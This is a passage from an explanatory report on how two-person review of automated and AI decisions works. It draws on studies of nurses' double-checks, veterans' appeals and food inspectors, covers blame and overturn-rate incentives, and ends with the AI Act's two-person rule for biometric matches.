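Earlier experiments that Cymek describes fit this pattern. In a simulated chemical plant where participants also had other tasks, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings cut their effort sharply, while first checkers did not. In a document-checking study, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Results were worst when people monitored a system at the same time. In one experiment, people in pairs checked so much less that together they did not verify a significantly larger share of the automated decisions than one person did.

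So the evidence gives more reason to worry about the second reviewer than the first, but it can't rule out a small effect on the first. Cymek's groups had about 20 people each, enough to detect only large differences, and even a rise from 10% to 13.7% could cancel most of the benefit of a second check. The participants also worked with strangers for about an hour, while R-07 and R-12 may work together for years and come to trust each other too much.

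### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify the patient, the drug and the dose before giving certain medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow this rule. In the observational studies it cites, nurses carried out from about half to nearly all of the required double-checks.

Even when two nurses check a dose, they rarely do so independently. Westbrook and colleagues, whose work Zhao and colleagues discuss, found that only about 1% of checks were fully independent. The first nurse may say the dose aloud and the second agree with it, which researchers call a *primed* check, and the nurses' signatures would not show that this had happened.

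It is also unclear how many errors double-checking prevents. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. This is little evidence for such a common safeguard, and it doesn't settle whether a properly independent check would work.

People may also skip most of a double-check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. The item they performed most often was checking the dosage, which fewer than half did.

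Zhao and colleagues list mostly practical obstacles, such as interruptions, time pressure and the lack of a free second nurse. Some nurses also skip the check on purpose when the risk seems low, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A company would face similar problems if it required a second approval for every command an agent runs.

It might be better to save the second reviewer for actions like deleting 1,200 records. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, offers some support for this. Double-checking the preparation of only high-alert drugs, the ones most likely to cause serious harm, detected errors more effectively than double-checking every drug. But the units may have differed in other ways, and a unit that reports more errors may just be better at recording them.

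### Why review helped food inspectors but not the veterans' board

The quality review programme at the Board of Veterans' Appeals is a much larger test. The Board's attorneys reviewed randomly chosen draft decisions, so the reviewed drafts were otherwise similar to the rest. Ho and colleagues compared the two groups and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the decision. They had nearly 600,000 cases, enough to estimate the effect precisely, so they are unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

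The comparison shows that a second look by skilled lawyers did little to improve the decisions they reviewed. It can't show whether the prospect of review made the judges less careful, because the Board chose the drafts after the judges had written them.

The explanation is probably the lenient standard described earlier, which kept the Board's reported accuracy rate high. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames, who once ran the quality review office, says in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that some of the Board's most talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number". According to GAO, the Board now also monitors what happens to its decisions in court as part of its quality assurance, which gives it a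 check it doesn't control.

A trial among food inspectors in King County, Washington, had better results. Ho and Becky Elias, a manager in the county's health department, randomly assigned half the inspectors to spend one day a week, for 16 weeks, visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two inspectors took turns leading the inspection, but each scored the restaurant independently. The pairs disagreed nearly 60% of the time about identical conditions. The department then used the most confusing violations as training topics.

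Inspectors in the programme detected 17–19% more violations on average. The increase came mainly from those who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so inspectors also became more consistent with each other. Some of the gain came from learning practical skills. For example, several inspectors learned from one colleague to ask delis to take apart their meat slicers, which can look spotless but be dirty inside.

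Finding more violations doesn't necessarily mean making more correct decisions, since nobody knew the correct findings for each restaurant. The trial also tested the joint visits and the training together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that inspectors still differed substantially afterwards.

Still, there are plausible reasons why this programme did more than the Board's. Both inspectors saw the kitchen, whereas the Board's attorneys started from a judge's draft. The inspectors decided on their own scores before comparing them. Their disagreements led to training, and finding them didn't worsen a score that the department wanted to protect.

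Peer review doesn't always work so well. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports a test of it at the US patent office. Patent examiners searched the scientific literature more and initially granted fewer applications, but the effects were weaker and the costs higher than earlier work had suggested. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* similarly finds that experiments on scientific peer review show changes in behaviour more clearly than better judgement.

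### What the second reviewer should see

The second reviewer could see the first decision, the reasons for it, or neither. Seeing the decision saves time but encourages agreement. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view, and a colleague's decision may well have the same effect.

Hiding the first decision can also lead to more false alarms. In Cymek's second experiment, the second inspectors, who saw their partner's marks, averaged 0.4 false alarms over the whole session, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. Cymek also cites a mammography study in which second readers who didn't know the first reader's result helped find marginally more cancers, but with slightly more false alarms. A blind check therefore makes most sense when a wrongful approval is much worse than a wrongful rejection.

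It also matters whether the second reviewer thinks a person or a machine made the first decision. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to regrade a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved an 8 and others saw one that deserved a 2, so the mark was always wrong. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

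| | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Mark too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the "colleague" label. When the mark was too lenient, Goulas and colleagues detected no difference between the labels, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gap of similar size.

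This was an unusually easy test, because the exercise listed which of the five answers were correct. Teachers who saw the "colleague" label still gave marks well over a point from the fair mark, so the mark they had seen first may have influenced them more than who gave it. In real grading, teachers would have to find the mistakes themselves, and they might rely on the AI either more or less. They would also have more at stake than in a short survey.

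A mark that is too harsh resembles a wrongful rejection in AI oversight. A second reviewer may be more willing to uphold the suspension of a trader's account if an AI imposed it than if a colleague did. The company could hide who imposed the suspension until the second reviewer has formed a view.

The second reviewer should probably see the evidence and record an answer before seeing the first decision and its reasons. The reasons are still worth showing afterwards because they may add something to the evidence. But in the heart-sound experiment, people abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's, and a second reviewer might do the same after seeing a respected colleague's. When the two independent answers differ on a high-stakes action, a third person should therefore settle it, because the company loses much of the protection of a second review if the second reviewer can simply switch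 to the first reviewer's answer.

### Who gets the blame

Elish (2019) coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the people behind it.

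R-07 could easily end up in that position. The prompt and the policy were both flawed, but R-07 gave the approval. If the company adds R-12 and changes nothing else, the policy will still be faulty and the company will have two people to blame instead of one.

Reviewers may also feel less responsible when they have no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, but depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with only one available response felt less responsible for the crash than the others, who felt about equally responsible whether they had two, four or six. The people with one response didn't hold the AI's developer more responsible, so some of the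 responsibility seems to have disappeared instead of moving to someone else.

These were feelings about a simulation, and Faas and colleagues didn't test whether people who feel less responsible are less careful. The single option also led to better decisions, because the AI always left the right option available until the last emergency. But a second reviewer who can in practice only confirm the first decision is in a similar position, and can't count on that option being right. R-12 should at least be able to stop the deletion, ask for more information, or approve the deletion for only some of the customers.

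A better arrangement is to give the two reviewers different jobs. R-07 could check that the list matches the policy, and R-12 could check the 1,200 customer numbers against recent orders in every system. According to research Cymek reviews, people loaf more when their work duplicates someone else's. Reviewers who use different information are also less likely to both miss the same mistake. If the deletion goes wrong anyway, the record will show which check failed.

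### When the overturn rate becomes a target

The company might try to keep R-07 careful by limiting how many of R-07's decisions R-12 can overturn, but this gives R-07 a reason to avoid deciding hard cases. Suppose R-07 makes 1,000 decisions and R-12 overturns 30 of them (3%), including 20 of the 50 hardest. If R-07 starts referring those 50 to R-12 "for advice", the overturn rate falls to 10 out of 950, or about 1%, although R-07 hasn't become any better at the job. Referring hard cases can be sensible, but R-12 then has to decide them without anyone checking the result.

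Like the adjudicator in Shavell's model, R-07 could also aim for whatever decision R-12 is likely to make. If the two are friends, R-12 may avoid overturning R-07's decisions at all. Giving R-12 a target number of mistakes to find would be no better, because R-12 could meet it by overturning reasonable decisions.

After King County began requiring restaurants to display ratings based on their inspections, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, the kind most directly linked to illness. Ho and Elias think the ratings made inspectors less strict. The ratings applied to restaurants, not inspectors, but each citation now had a public consequence that an inspector might prefer to avoid.

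A company can still learn from overturned decisions by using disagreements to find unclear rules and choose topics for training, as the food inspectors' department did. If it needs to evaluate individual reviewers, planted cases are fairer because the right answer doesn't depend on what a colleague thinks.

### The two-person rule in the AI Act

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires a second reviewer only when a remote biometric identification system matches someone. The organisation using the system may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door. Like the Act's other duties for Annex III systems, it doesn't apply yet.

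The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the safeguard may be missing where people need it most.

Because both people have to agree, the rule lets through fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly turns down 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, the pair will confirm only 1% of false matches but turn down 19% of true ones (1 − 0.9²). That is usually sensible when the alternative is detaining an innocent person. The 1% is optimistic, though, because a lookalike in a blurred photo is likely to fool both people.

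The article requires separate verification but doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer. A recital, part of the Act's introductory explanation, allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and suggests that having the system log both verifications automatically could be enough. A log could then show two confirmations even if the second person saw the first answer and clicked "confirm" two seconds later. To make the second check useful, the organisation should hide the first answer until the second person has decided, and record how long each person looked at the images.
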